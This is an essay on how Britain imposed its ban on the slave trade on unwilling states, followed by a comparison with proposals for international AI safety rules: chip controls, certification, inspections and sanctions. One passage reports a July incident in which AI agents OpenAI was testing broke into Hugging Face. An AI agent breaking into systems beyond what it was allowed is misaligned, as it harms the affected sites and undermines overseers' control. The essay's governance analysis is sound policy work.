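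Rank mattered even among Europeans. By custom, each party to a treaty received a copy with its own language and signature first. Britain and France did not do this for the Hanse Towns (Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck), so those cities came last even in their own copies. When somebody put English first in four of the five copies instead of one, the French ambassador refused to sign until the mistake was corrected. Prussia and Russia were too proud to join a text that others had written, so they refused in 1834 and Palmerston had to start a new negotiation.

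Keene's division between civilised and barbarous cannot explain why Hamburg ranked below Paris, since everyone counted both as civilised. Size and power explain that well enough. His division better explains the West African case, where the drafts show that officials deliberately lowered the other party's rank.

James Bandinel, who ran the Foreign Office's slave-trade department, wrote the first draft of a treaty with African rulers in February 1839. Under it, the rulers would have stopped and searched suspected slavers in their own territory and tried them in their own courts. The Queen's Advocate, the government's legal adviser, approved the draft, but Palmerston then told Bandinel to strip it "of all diplomatic language and expressions", because he wanted a simple agreement instead of "a regular convention between power & power". In the second draft, only British ships could enforce the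 terms and only British courts could judge cases. In December 1840 Palmerston removed the word "treaty" as well. James Stephen of the Colonial Office explained that the change was meant to distinguish agreements with "barbarous Chiefs" from the compacts of civilised states.

Palmerston's stated reason was that African rulers might not understand a formal treaty. *Peace and palaver* (Smith 2009) gives good grounds for doubting him. West African states sent each other embassies that had some immunity, negotiated by a shared protocol, and made solemn treaties, with sanctions for breaking them. Some also sent embassies to Europe.

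Britain treated Ecuador and Aboh differently in two texts from 1841. In the treaty with Ecuador, which an Act of Parliament reprinted in *Legislation on the slave trade*, Britain and the republic together "declare the Traffic in Slaves abolished for ever". Three months later British commissioners on the Niger signed what now circulates as the *Treaty between the Queen of Great Britain, and Obi Osaï*, the ruler of Aboh. Its text describes it as an agreement, and its first article abolishes the trade only "in the Abòh country". Neither Ecuador nor Aboh could have resisted the Royal Navy at sea, so strength cannot explain the difference. This supports Keene, with the qualification that Palmerston chose the doctrine that suited him. The law did not compel him, since the Queen's Advocate had been content with a regular treaty in 1839.

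Zanzibar did not freely choose its treaty with Britain, though the two sides were formally treated as equals. *The Slave Trade of East Africa* reproduces the treaty's text, in which Sultan Barghash and Queen Victoria appoint representatives as equals would. Barghash had refused the treaty for months and gave way when Britain threatened to blockade his island. UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain and Zanzibar* dates Zanzibar's ratification to 5 June 1873.

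### Algiers and Lagos

In the spring of 1816 the British admiral Lord Exmouth visited Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli to ransom European captives and press the rulers to stop enslaving Christians. Tunis and Tripoli agreed, but Algiers held out. Exmouth came back in August with a Dutch squadron and bombarded the city for most of a day. The Dey, its ruler, then freed more than a thousand captives and gave up the practice.

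The attack on Algiers ended a real wrong, and Britain gained little from it directly because few of the captives were British. But it is hard to reconcile with Le Louis, in which Scott ruled sixteen months later that Britain could not even search a French slave ship without France's consent. A lawyer could have answered that the captives at Algiers came from European states that wanted them back, whereas no recognised government was asking for the people Le Louis had sailed to buy, but that is hardly a moral distinction. The settlement covered only Christians, and Africans enslaved in Algiers stayed enslaved. When France invaded Algiers in 1830, it gave the suppression of piracy and Christian slavery among its reasons.

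Britain at least had an invitation to intervene at Lagos, in what is now Nigeria. Kosoko had driven his uncle Akitoye from the throne in 1845, and Akitoye promised to end the slave trade if the British restored him. In late December 1851 British warships took the town, losing 15 men killed and 75 wounded. Akitoye signed a treaty against the slave trade on 1 January 1852.

An exile's invitation is a poor substitute for a government's consent, because almost any claimant to a throne could supply one. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* traces the consequences through further interventions in 1853 and 1861, when Britain annexed Lagos. In the *Treaty with Lagos, 1861*, Akitoye's successor Docemo gives the Queen "the port and Island of Lagos" for ever, so that she can protect its people and end the slave trade. One of the two men who signed for Britain commanded a warship, the Prometheus.

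### How the norm spread

Political scientists have several accounts of how norms spread between states, and different accounts fit the campaign against the slave trade in different places. The differences matter for legitimacy because a state has less reason to object to a norm it was persuaded to adopt than to one forced on it by bombardment.

In a 1998 article on norms, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argue that campaigners first persuade some governments, until they reach a tipping point at roughly a third of all states, including the ones that matter most to the cause. Other governments then follow because they want to look respectable. Palmerston appealed to this wish in South America. He had his envoys tell Venezuela that a treaty would raise it "in the eyes of" Europe, and tell Argentina that it would be classed with the great powers of the old world. Most of these republics had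 few slavers to give up, so they could gain respectability without losing much. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021) finds that a growing consensus from the mid-1840s condemned slavery as a crime against humanity.

Persuasion worked much less well on Portugal, Spain and Brazil, whose ships carried more captives after their governments condemned the trade than before. To change opinion in Lisbon, Palmerston agreed to pay the *Lisbon Mail* £300 a year from the Secret Service Fund, and his envoy bought the support of a Portuguese paper for £150. The British envoy in Rio also bought press support, because slave traders were already paying editors to take their side. Palmerston told a colleague in 1850 that persuasion seldom worked "unless there is compulsion of some sort, nearer or further off behind it".

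Ethan Nadelmann's 1990 account fits Palmerston better. He describes prohibition regimes, in which reformers get people to see an ordinary trade as a crime, and powerful states then press others to ban it and police those that refuse. Portugal in 1839 and Brazil in 1850 fit this pattern well. The United States does not, because it banned the trade in the same year as Britain and then resisted British policing for half a century.

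John Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan, also writing in 1990, describe socialisation by a dominant power, in which leaders of weaker states comply for rewards or out of fear and later come to believe in what they are doing. Brazil is the obvious test. It kept the trade closed after British warships left its waters in 1852, which suggests belief. But the Aberdeen Act stayed in force until 1869, so the cabinet in Rio also had reason to fear that the ships would return. The evidence on slave landings cannot show whether belief or fear kept the trade closed.

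Amitav Acharya (2004) examines how local people reshape foreign norms to fit their own purposes. Akitoye used abolition to regain his throne. Brazilian abolitionists kept citing the law of 1831 long after their government had stopped enforcing it. *Removing Rulers in the Niger Delta, 1887–1897* (Lobban, 2021) describes how King Jaja of Opobo signed Britain's standard treaty of protection but struck out the clause on free trade. Britain eventually detained him. Local adaptation depends on the stronger party tolerating it, and in West Africa Britain often did not.

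### The argument for imposing the norm

Put as simply as possible, the case for what Britain did has four premises:

1. The slave trade was a grave wrong.
2. Its victims had no voice in the states that refused to stop it.
3. Britain asked for consent before it used force.
4. Britain bound itself by the rule it imposed.

If all four hold, a refusing government had no good complaint when Britain acted without its agreement.

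By the 1830s hardly any government disputed that the slave trade was a grave wrong, since the reluctant states had themselves signed condemnations of it. The usual objection is that Britain lacked the standing to impose the norm. Until Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, Britain held about 750,000 people in slavery in its own colonies, and McGregor notes that the Act left slavery in India almost untouched.

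Hypocrisy is a reason to distrust the accuser, but it does not weaken the claim of a captive on a Spanish ship. The dates also help Britain's case. Its orders against Portuguese ships, the Aberdeen Act and the raids on Brazilian harbours all came after it had freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies. Before then, it had mostly paid and bargained, though Algiers was an exception. Even so, the norm did not cover the whole wrong. In 1844 the navy instructed its officers in Africa that Britain claimed no right to interfere with domestic slavery.

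The argument about voice seems to me the best of the four.

A state's decisions ordinarily deserve respect because they express, at least roughly, the will of the people who live with the results. But when Portugal refused a treaty, it represented its merchants and planters, not the captives, who had never been part of the Portuguese people and suffered nearly all the harm.

But nearly every government of the time ruled people who had no say. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* notes that only about one British man in seven could vote after 1832. Nobody thinks this entitled a foreign navy to shell a British port. Lack of a say can justify force only when there is also a very grave wrong, and then only against the people committing it. That condition allows searching a slave ship but not burning a town.

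In December 1844 three freed Africans from Sierra Leone, Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp, told a magistrate at Freetown that men to the south had captured them and sold them to a Spanish slaver. Two months later Commodore Jones burned three towns in the Gallinas to punish the ruling family, and three local people died. For once the victims of the trade had been heard, but those who suffered for it were largely villagers with no more say than the captives. British officials did not always listen, either. In 1850 Africans whom the court at Rio had freed wrote to the British consul that they were "slaves until death in this House of Correction", after nineteen years of a fourteen-year apprenticeship, and he filed the letter.

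Britain's claim to have sought consent first is solid for Portugal, with which it negotiated for years before Palmerston's orders of 1839. The claim is much weaker for West Africa, although Palmerston's government wrote careful instructions, called "the formula", for officers there. An officer was to show the ruler respect, argue that lawful trade would pay him better than slaving, and offer him 5 percent of the British goods sold in his country. If the ruler still refused, the officer was to leave on friendly terms.

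In November 1840 Captain Joseph Denman went to the Gallinas to rescue British subjects held there. He burned eight barracoons (the sheds where traders kept captives before shipping them) and freed more than 800 people. He also obtained a treaty. Siaka's son, Prince Manna, later said that Denman had threatened to shoot him unless he signed. Denman's own report does not mention this. Palmerston praised the raid, comparing it to taking a wasps' nest instead of "catching the wasps one by one". Palmerston soon told the Admiralty that officers could destroy barracoons even where a ruler would not agree.

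Defenders can answer that defeated states have always signed peace treaties under threat, and that such treaties still bind. If so, Britain was relying on victory and could not also claim consent. The freeing of 800 people has to be defended differently, on the ground that the wrong was grave enough to justify raiding the traders' sheds without the ruler's permission. That defence is plausible and does not depend on Manna's signature.

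Britain also accepted some limits on itself. It opened its own merchant ships to foreign search and paid damages for wrongful captures, and its own court returned Le Louis. Its agreements with African rulers contained no such reciprocity. Burón, the Spanish trader who owned the barracoons, sued Denman in an English court and lost, because the government's approval had made the raid an act of state that the court could not judge. That rule protects any raid that ministers approve afterwards, whereas in Le Louis in 1817 Scott had been willing to rule against the navy.

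The Admiralty tested the principle again in 1875, when it told captains to return enslaved people who had taken refuge on British ships in foreign waters. After a public outcry, the government appointed a commission to examine its obligations. *Slavery and International Law* starts from that commission and argues that praise for white abolitionists hides how long international law sustained slavery and the slave trade. That is right about Le Louis and the Maria da Gloria, but less fair to the search treaties, which were also part of international law and led to joint courts freeing nearly 80,000 people.

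The hardest objection is that Britain, which first went to the Niger and Lagos to stop the slave trade, was governing there by the end of the century. Lobban describes how officials claimed growing powers over rulers who had signed treaties of protection, and detained Jaja, Nana Olomu and Ovonramwen of Benin when they stood in the way.

A later abuse does not make an earlier search unlawful, and Britain might well have expanded into the Niger Delta without any campaign against slavers. But later ministers with other aims were not responsible for what happened at Lagos. Palmerston was foreign secretary when the navy attacked the town in 1851 and prime minister when Britain annexed it ten years later, and both times the stated purpose was to end the slave trade. Britain could have policed the port under the treaty it already had, as it policed most of the coast. The captives' lack of a voice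 is a reason to stop the ships that carried them, and perhaps to burn the sheds that held them, but it does not justify annexing Docemo's island.

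## How AI safety rules are meant to reach states outside an agreement

Britain extended its rule against the slave trade to states that did not want it, and several groups of researchers have proposed ways of doing the same for AI safety rules. Such rules are limits or duties that governments would place on the developers of the most capable AI systems to prevent severe harm. No group of governments has adopted any of these proposals in full. By November 2026 the United States, the most important state to reach because the leading developers are based there, was rejecting international regulation of AI in any form.

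### Why a rule kept by some states may fail

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models, trained on very large and varied data, that are capable enough to endanger public safety. Building one takes thousands of specialised chips, and only American and Chinese companies do it at the highest level, but anyone with an internet connection can use many of these models. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can copy and run it. Chinese models with published weights already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to an opinion article in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

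The harms also cross borders. Trager and colleagues give the example of someone designing a biological agent with AI in one country and releasing it in another. They add that competition pushes firms and states to take greater risks.

How much outsiders matter depends on what the rule is for. A rule against leaking patients' records protects people wherever it applies, whatever other states do, but a ban on building a certain kind of system protects nobody if one developer builds it anyway. A duty to test models before release falls in between, because it makes the tested models safer but lets rivals who skip the tests release sooner.

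In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (late 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with today's methods. They want a halt of several decades, and both delays are far too short for that. But a testing rule that held up each release by a few weeks could fit inside a six-month lead, so the figures are a weaker argument against modest rules than against a ban.

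### What governments have agreed

These are the main arrangements and their members.

| Arrangement | Who is in it | Who is outside | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Most of the world, which had no invitation | Nothing that anyone could check |
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign | China and India, among others | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with an exemption for national security |
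| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Nothing that anyone could check |
| EU AI Act | EU members, and any company that offers a model there | Models that nobody offers in the EU | Testing, security and incident reports for the largest models |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nobody, formally | Reports and talks |
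| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the EU | The United States, China and India | Nothing yet |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six American companies | Foreign developers | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | Everyone else | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) observe in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many earlier efforts rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have the heaviest duties, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The EU did not need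 the consent of the United States or China, but its leverage comes from its market, so a company that never sells there can ignore the Act.

The Call for Control went further on paper. Its signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. They want companies to face mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body that would set standards and check compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They point to an incident that July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel said the break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing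 safeguards.

When the UN Security Council discussed AI that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of dangers to all humanity. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control there, according to The Indian Express. Trump then announced his own accord with the companies. They promised to monitor their models internally, set up a team to verify that monitoring, and accept outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", which leaves companies free to drop them.

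The arrangement between Washington and Beijing is narrower still. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it would mainly cover accidents with serious consequences, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The Tribune makes the same criticism, noting that Moscow and Washington both knew what a nuclear incident was when they set up their hotline in 1963, while there is no agreed definition of an AI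 incident.

### What has happened since October

The next talks took place in Shenzhen, China, in November, around a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. On 10 November, before the talks, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

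Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements. Xi's own words were more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, which quotes Chinese state media, he called for the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". A promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify because it concerns what happens inside a command post. The Chinese account of the wider talks promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

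Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

The United States was meanwhile building a different kind of club. On 15 November, it and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, under an initiative called Pax Silica. *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, published by Asianet Newsable, lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. As the article describes it, the initiative secures materials for the AI industry and places no safety duties on developers.

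A day later Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries' data centres. Head Topics reports in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule covers Singapore even though it had signed the Call for Control in September and the Pax Silica declaration the day before the rule appeared.

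### Closing markets to uncertified states

Trager and colleagues proposed the most developed version of this idea in 2023. It has the same logic as the sugar boycott that Castlereagh failed to get at Vienna, and would work in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards and set up an International AI Organization.
2. The organization examines how well each state regulates its own developers, and certifies the state rather than any company.
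3. Certified states ban imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain used AI from an uncertified state.
4. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states.
5. After a set period, a state has to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate.

The fifth step solves a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government would rather let others bear the cost. A government that kept trading with outsiders would lose its own certificate. Each government would therefore have a reason to enforce the rules without coordinating with the others, and they would have to coordinate to escape that duty.

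Parts of this have precedents. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the proposal's models, assesses whole countries on their controls against money laundering, and banks become wary of those that fail. Inspectors from the new organization would deal mainly with national regulators, so a government would not have to show its companies' secrets to foreigners.

The import ban looks like the weakest part. A customs officer can count car parts, but he cannot tell whether the engineer who designed them used a model from an uncertified country. Members would have to rely on declarations by exporters, who would have a strong incentive to lie. The plan also covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

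The threat would work much better on a small exporting country than on the United States. If the United States stayed out, members would have to turn away goods made with the help of American models, which much of their own industry probably uses. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the design within six months of a global summit. The first summit met in November 2023, and three years later the Call for Control was still proposing that the UN consider such a body.

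### Controlling the supply of chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects, frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state that had not joined. Such a state could still use chips it already had, so members would also need to find those.

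The United States already controls chip exports, but not to enforce safety rules. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has suggested that China might buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are out of date, but China cannot earn better chips by accepting safety rules. These controls may slow a rival down without giving it a reason to change its behaviour.

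An export control also gives the target a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence because it was building up domestic production, though he thought it was many years behind. If he is right about the gap, the control will work for some time, but it would become much less effective once China could supply itself and other states outside the agreement.

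The controls would face a second problem even if China never caught up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as training methods improve. A stock of chips that is harmless today could therefore do nine times as much in two years, even if no one smuggled in any more.

### Rewarding states that join

Every proposal also offers something to members. Trager and colleagues want their organization, or a companion body, to share safe AI technology widely. The organization would also monitor companies for governments that lack the staff, which would let a poor country join cheaply. Scher and colleagues' proposal offers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They took their preamble from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to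 acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Many governments say they want access to AI resources. In September 2026 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for wider access in a declaration that ITWeb describes in *Balancing the AI revolution*. South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub. An offer of computing power might therefore bring many states into an agreement.

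Governments that offered outside states chips and models in return for inspections would be promising things that belong mostly to private companies. It is unclear who would pay, or whether the offer would be better than what those states can get anyway. A state that can already run a capable Chinese model for the price of the electricity might not accept inspections in return for a slightly better one. Open-weight models probably weaken this inducement more than any diplomatic objection does, though they matter less to a state that wants to train its own models.

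### Inspecting developers and counting chips

A member also needs to know that the others are keeping the rules. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, in which a network of national AI safety institutes would do much of the checking. The treaty would cover any developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computation for training. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and how the company was run. If they found the risk unacceptable, the institutes could order a pause.

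The plan is one of the easier proposals to start because it uses institutes several governments have already set up. But the tests available to auditors are poor. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Governments would also have to agree on a computation threshold, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Audits would also cover only developers whose governments have joined.

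Scher and colleagues rely more on counting hardware. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Both limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, each took four or five times as many operations as the upper limit. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and members would move every large cluster into facilities where inspectors could monitor its use. Private owners could keep up to 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

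At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. The cap alone therefore cannot stop people from training smaller models without approval. Training methods would also keep improving. At the rate the authors cite, a model that first took two years to train on those chips would take 81 days after two years of improvement and nine days after four. This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods, and why the authors expect to lower the limits over time.

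Members could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site on another member's territory. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. Scher and colleagues took the mechanism from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed how inspections are approved. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, whereas their draft requires the consent of every member of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. The two governments could still spy on each other, and the draft forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide sites from them.

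States outside the agreement would not have promised to admit inspectors, so members would watch them by satellite and other intelligence. Members could also offer asylum to insiders who reported dangerous work. The draft encourages this surveillance but does not require it, on the assumption that governments would want to do it anyway.

### Sanctions and force

Scher and colleagues think denying chips might not be enough. Members would next try diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Every member would promise to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not to obstruct them. The text does not exempt non-members, so they would be subject to enforcement of an agreement they had never signed.

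Scher and colleagues justify this by the size of the danger. The nuclear treaty is widely thought to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, even though several states stayed out and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, and they compare one such system in an outsider's hands to a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, an outsider's consent matters about as little as the consent of a state preparing to release a plague.

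The whole argument rests on the risk of extinction being serious, and governments do not agree that it is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts accept a chance of around 10 percent, but opinions vary widely. They also concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. A government that thought the risk negligible would see sanctions as an attack on its industry. The draft also makes mistakes more likely by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even if the model is for a country's schools.

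The United States and China would each have a veto on the council and would probably not approve measures against themselves or their close allies, so in practice the measures would fall mainly on states that neither of them protected. Individual members might still act alone, since the council can only recommend some of the harsher steps. The agreement's proponents admit that there is no political will for it yet, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

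### What states without frontier developers say

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix collected governments' statements in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) and found several governments similarly worried that safety measures would widen the existing technology gap. President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention and said that a common legal framework was "long overdue". President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, which has a large chip industry, wanted to make sure that "no country or individual is excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI".

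These governments object mainly to other people writing the safety rules, not to the idea of having them. Kenya and Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control, and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. According to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026), delegates in Shanghai that July warned that a fragmented system could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich countries. The Tribune's complaint about the American and Chinese channel is similar. The channel may reduce the risk of a misunderstanding between the two powers, but it gives nobody else any information or say.

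*Rise of new form of 'digital colonialism' in AI era*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes the case more harshly, accusing the United States of turning developing countries into permanent customers by controlling chips, cloud computing and standards. The charge is partly competitive, since China has frontier developers and wants to sell to the same countries. But the worry is still valid, because a country that rents all its AI from abroad can lose it when a foreign government changes an export rule.

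Pakistan's warning applies most strongly to Scher and colleagues' draft. If Pakistan joined, it would have no seat on the Executive Council unless the two founders gave it one, and any university there with more than 16 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility. If it stayed out, it would lose access to AI chips because no member would sell them to it. Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that the agreement could adapt quickly to new technology. They could also argue that Pakistanis would die with everyone else if the agreement failed. That follows from their premise and gives Pakistan a reason to want a rule, but it doesn't explain why two other countries should run it.

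Trager and colleagues give a better answer. Their organization's board would include states without frontier developers, and the standards would bind the certified states that make the technology as well as those that buy it. But a board that represents more interests will take longer to agree. According to The Indian Express, UN experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven voluntary norms.

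## Where the slave-trade precedent fits AI and where it fails

Plans for AI rules draw heavily on historical precedents. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification scheme partly on the controls against money laundering, and Scher and colleagues took clauses from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The campaign against the slave trade is much older, but in one respect it is closer to AI than those treaties are. Britain was trying to stop a profitable private business that several governments wanted to protect, whereas the treaties mostly restrain governments.

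### Which history to use

Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. If dangerous AI stays expensive to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can watch, he thinks an international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit it. If it becomes easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be the better guide. Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people would guess. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

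*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on three books about technology and power, argues for studying past technologies because preoccupation with the newest systems hides how often public and private interests have clashed before. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, drew her lessons from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet, but the essay calls these "curious examples". One businessman, Elon Musk, now dominates the American space programme, and fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, which made its limits easier to settle.

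Historians of abolition also have reasons to be cautious about the precedent. Jean-François Mouhot, writing about abolition as a model for climate policy, called it a "dangerous abuse of history" to claim that a refusal to compromise ended the slave trade. Castlereagh did compromise, accepting five more years of French slaving and letting Portugal keep its southern trade. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Making Sense of Moral Change* attributes the rise of British abolitionism in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. If he is right, the campaign grew out of conditions that no government can recreate, and its methods may not work without them. The stage-by-stage parallels that follow are inferences from the history and deserve the same caution.

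### Declaration and inducement

The Vienna declaration condemned the slave trade without setting a date, and the AI declarations since 2023 have the same weakness. But the Vienna text was stronger because France, Spain and Portugal all signed it and acknowledged an obligation, so British ministers could cite it against them for years. The United States and China have not signed the Call for Control, so nobody can hold them to it. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it asks for so little that neither could easily break it.

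The envoys at Vienna also condemned a practice that everyone could recognise, since a shipowner in Nantes knew whether he was buying captives. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) finds that the main gap in global AI governance is the absence of red lines, especially against AI that people could not control or contain. That line is harder to draw than the one in 1815 because a developer may not know whether a model is controllable until it has built one.

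*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that voluntary steps, such as sellers of computing power checking who their customers are, will build agreement before formal treaties. Britain's campaign also went from a loose declaration to binding treaties, but Spain and Portugal signed treaties allowing searches of their ships because Britain paid them, not because they had grown used to the idea.

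An AI agreement that set a future date for limiting large training runs would give developers a reason to start as many as possible beforehand, as Spain's 1820 deadline gave Cuban planters a reason to buy enslaved people. Members could avoid Britain's mistake of paying Spain in full before the complete ban began, which left Britain with nothing to withhold. A government that offers access to computing power in its own data centres can cut off that access if the other side cheats, but it would lose that leverage if it shipped the chips instead.

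Josephine Schwab, who leads an AI governance research team at Arcadia Impact, would rather penalise states that leave an agreement. She thinks the Paris climate agreement failed partly because governments could leave without penalty, while the Montréal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, included trade measures against states that did not sign. Castlereagh's sugar boycott would have worked in a similar way, but he could not secure it. A boycott needs the big buyers to join, and in AI those are the United States and China.

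Britain was richer than the states it paid to act against the slave trade. The United States and China have the two largest economies in the world, so no other country could afford to buy their consent to a norm on AI.

### Search and trial

Governments condemned the slave trade long before they would let a foreign officer search their ships, and inspection will probably be the hardest thing to agree on for AI too. John Quincy Adams feared that searches would lead to impressment. The modern counterpart is the fear that an inspector sent to measure a training run will leave with a company's trade secrets or find out what the army is doing with the same chips.

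The Dutch accepted searches once their treaty limited where and how British officers could make them. An AI agreement could similarly limit inspectors to measuring the size of a training run, without access to the model itself, if the measurements are good enough to allow that.

Tsar Alexander proposed a neutral fleet in 1818 so that nobody would have to trust the Royal Navy. *Silicon Sovereigns* summarises Waqar Zaidi's history of a similar effort, the British and American attempts between 1920 and 1950 to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. Many plans for a global air force assumed it would consist of particular countries' aircraft, usually the planner's own, flying under an international flag. The Economist was wary of France's motives for supporting the idea. The plans failed as completely as the Tsar's had, but they led to more modest oversight of civil aviation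 and atomic energy. Governments seem more willing to accept neutral inspectors than a neutral force.

The mixed commissions settled disagreements by lot, so neither government could block a judgment, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own sites. A lottery would be a crude way to judge a data centre, but it is better than giving the country under inspection a veto.

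The courts also had empty seats, which often left British officials to decide alone. Few states have people who can test a frontier model, so a joint AI panel could easily have the same problem. When Australia announced plans for independent testing in November 2026, the head of the country's professional body for computing asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

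### Loopholes and force

An AI rule that banned certain training runs but let anyone keep thousands of idle chips ready to start one would have the same loophole as the early search treaties, which protected slave ships with no captives aboard. The monitored facilities in Scher and colleagues' draft are in effect an equipment clause, the later treaty provision that let patrols seize ships fitted out for slaving even when they were empty.

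An honest merchant ship had little use for shackles and a slave deck, but the chips that could train a forbidden model are also useful for drug research or running a shop's website, so having them is weak evidence of a violation. An inspector would need to know what the chips had been computing, and the owner of a disguised cluster would try to make a banned run look like ordinary business. Inspectors would therefore often make mistakes, and an AI agreement should probably copy the search treaties' rule of compensation for wrongful detentions.

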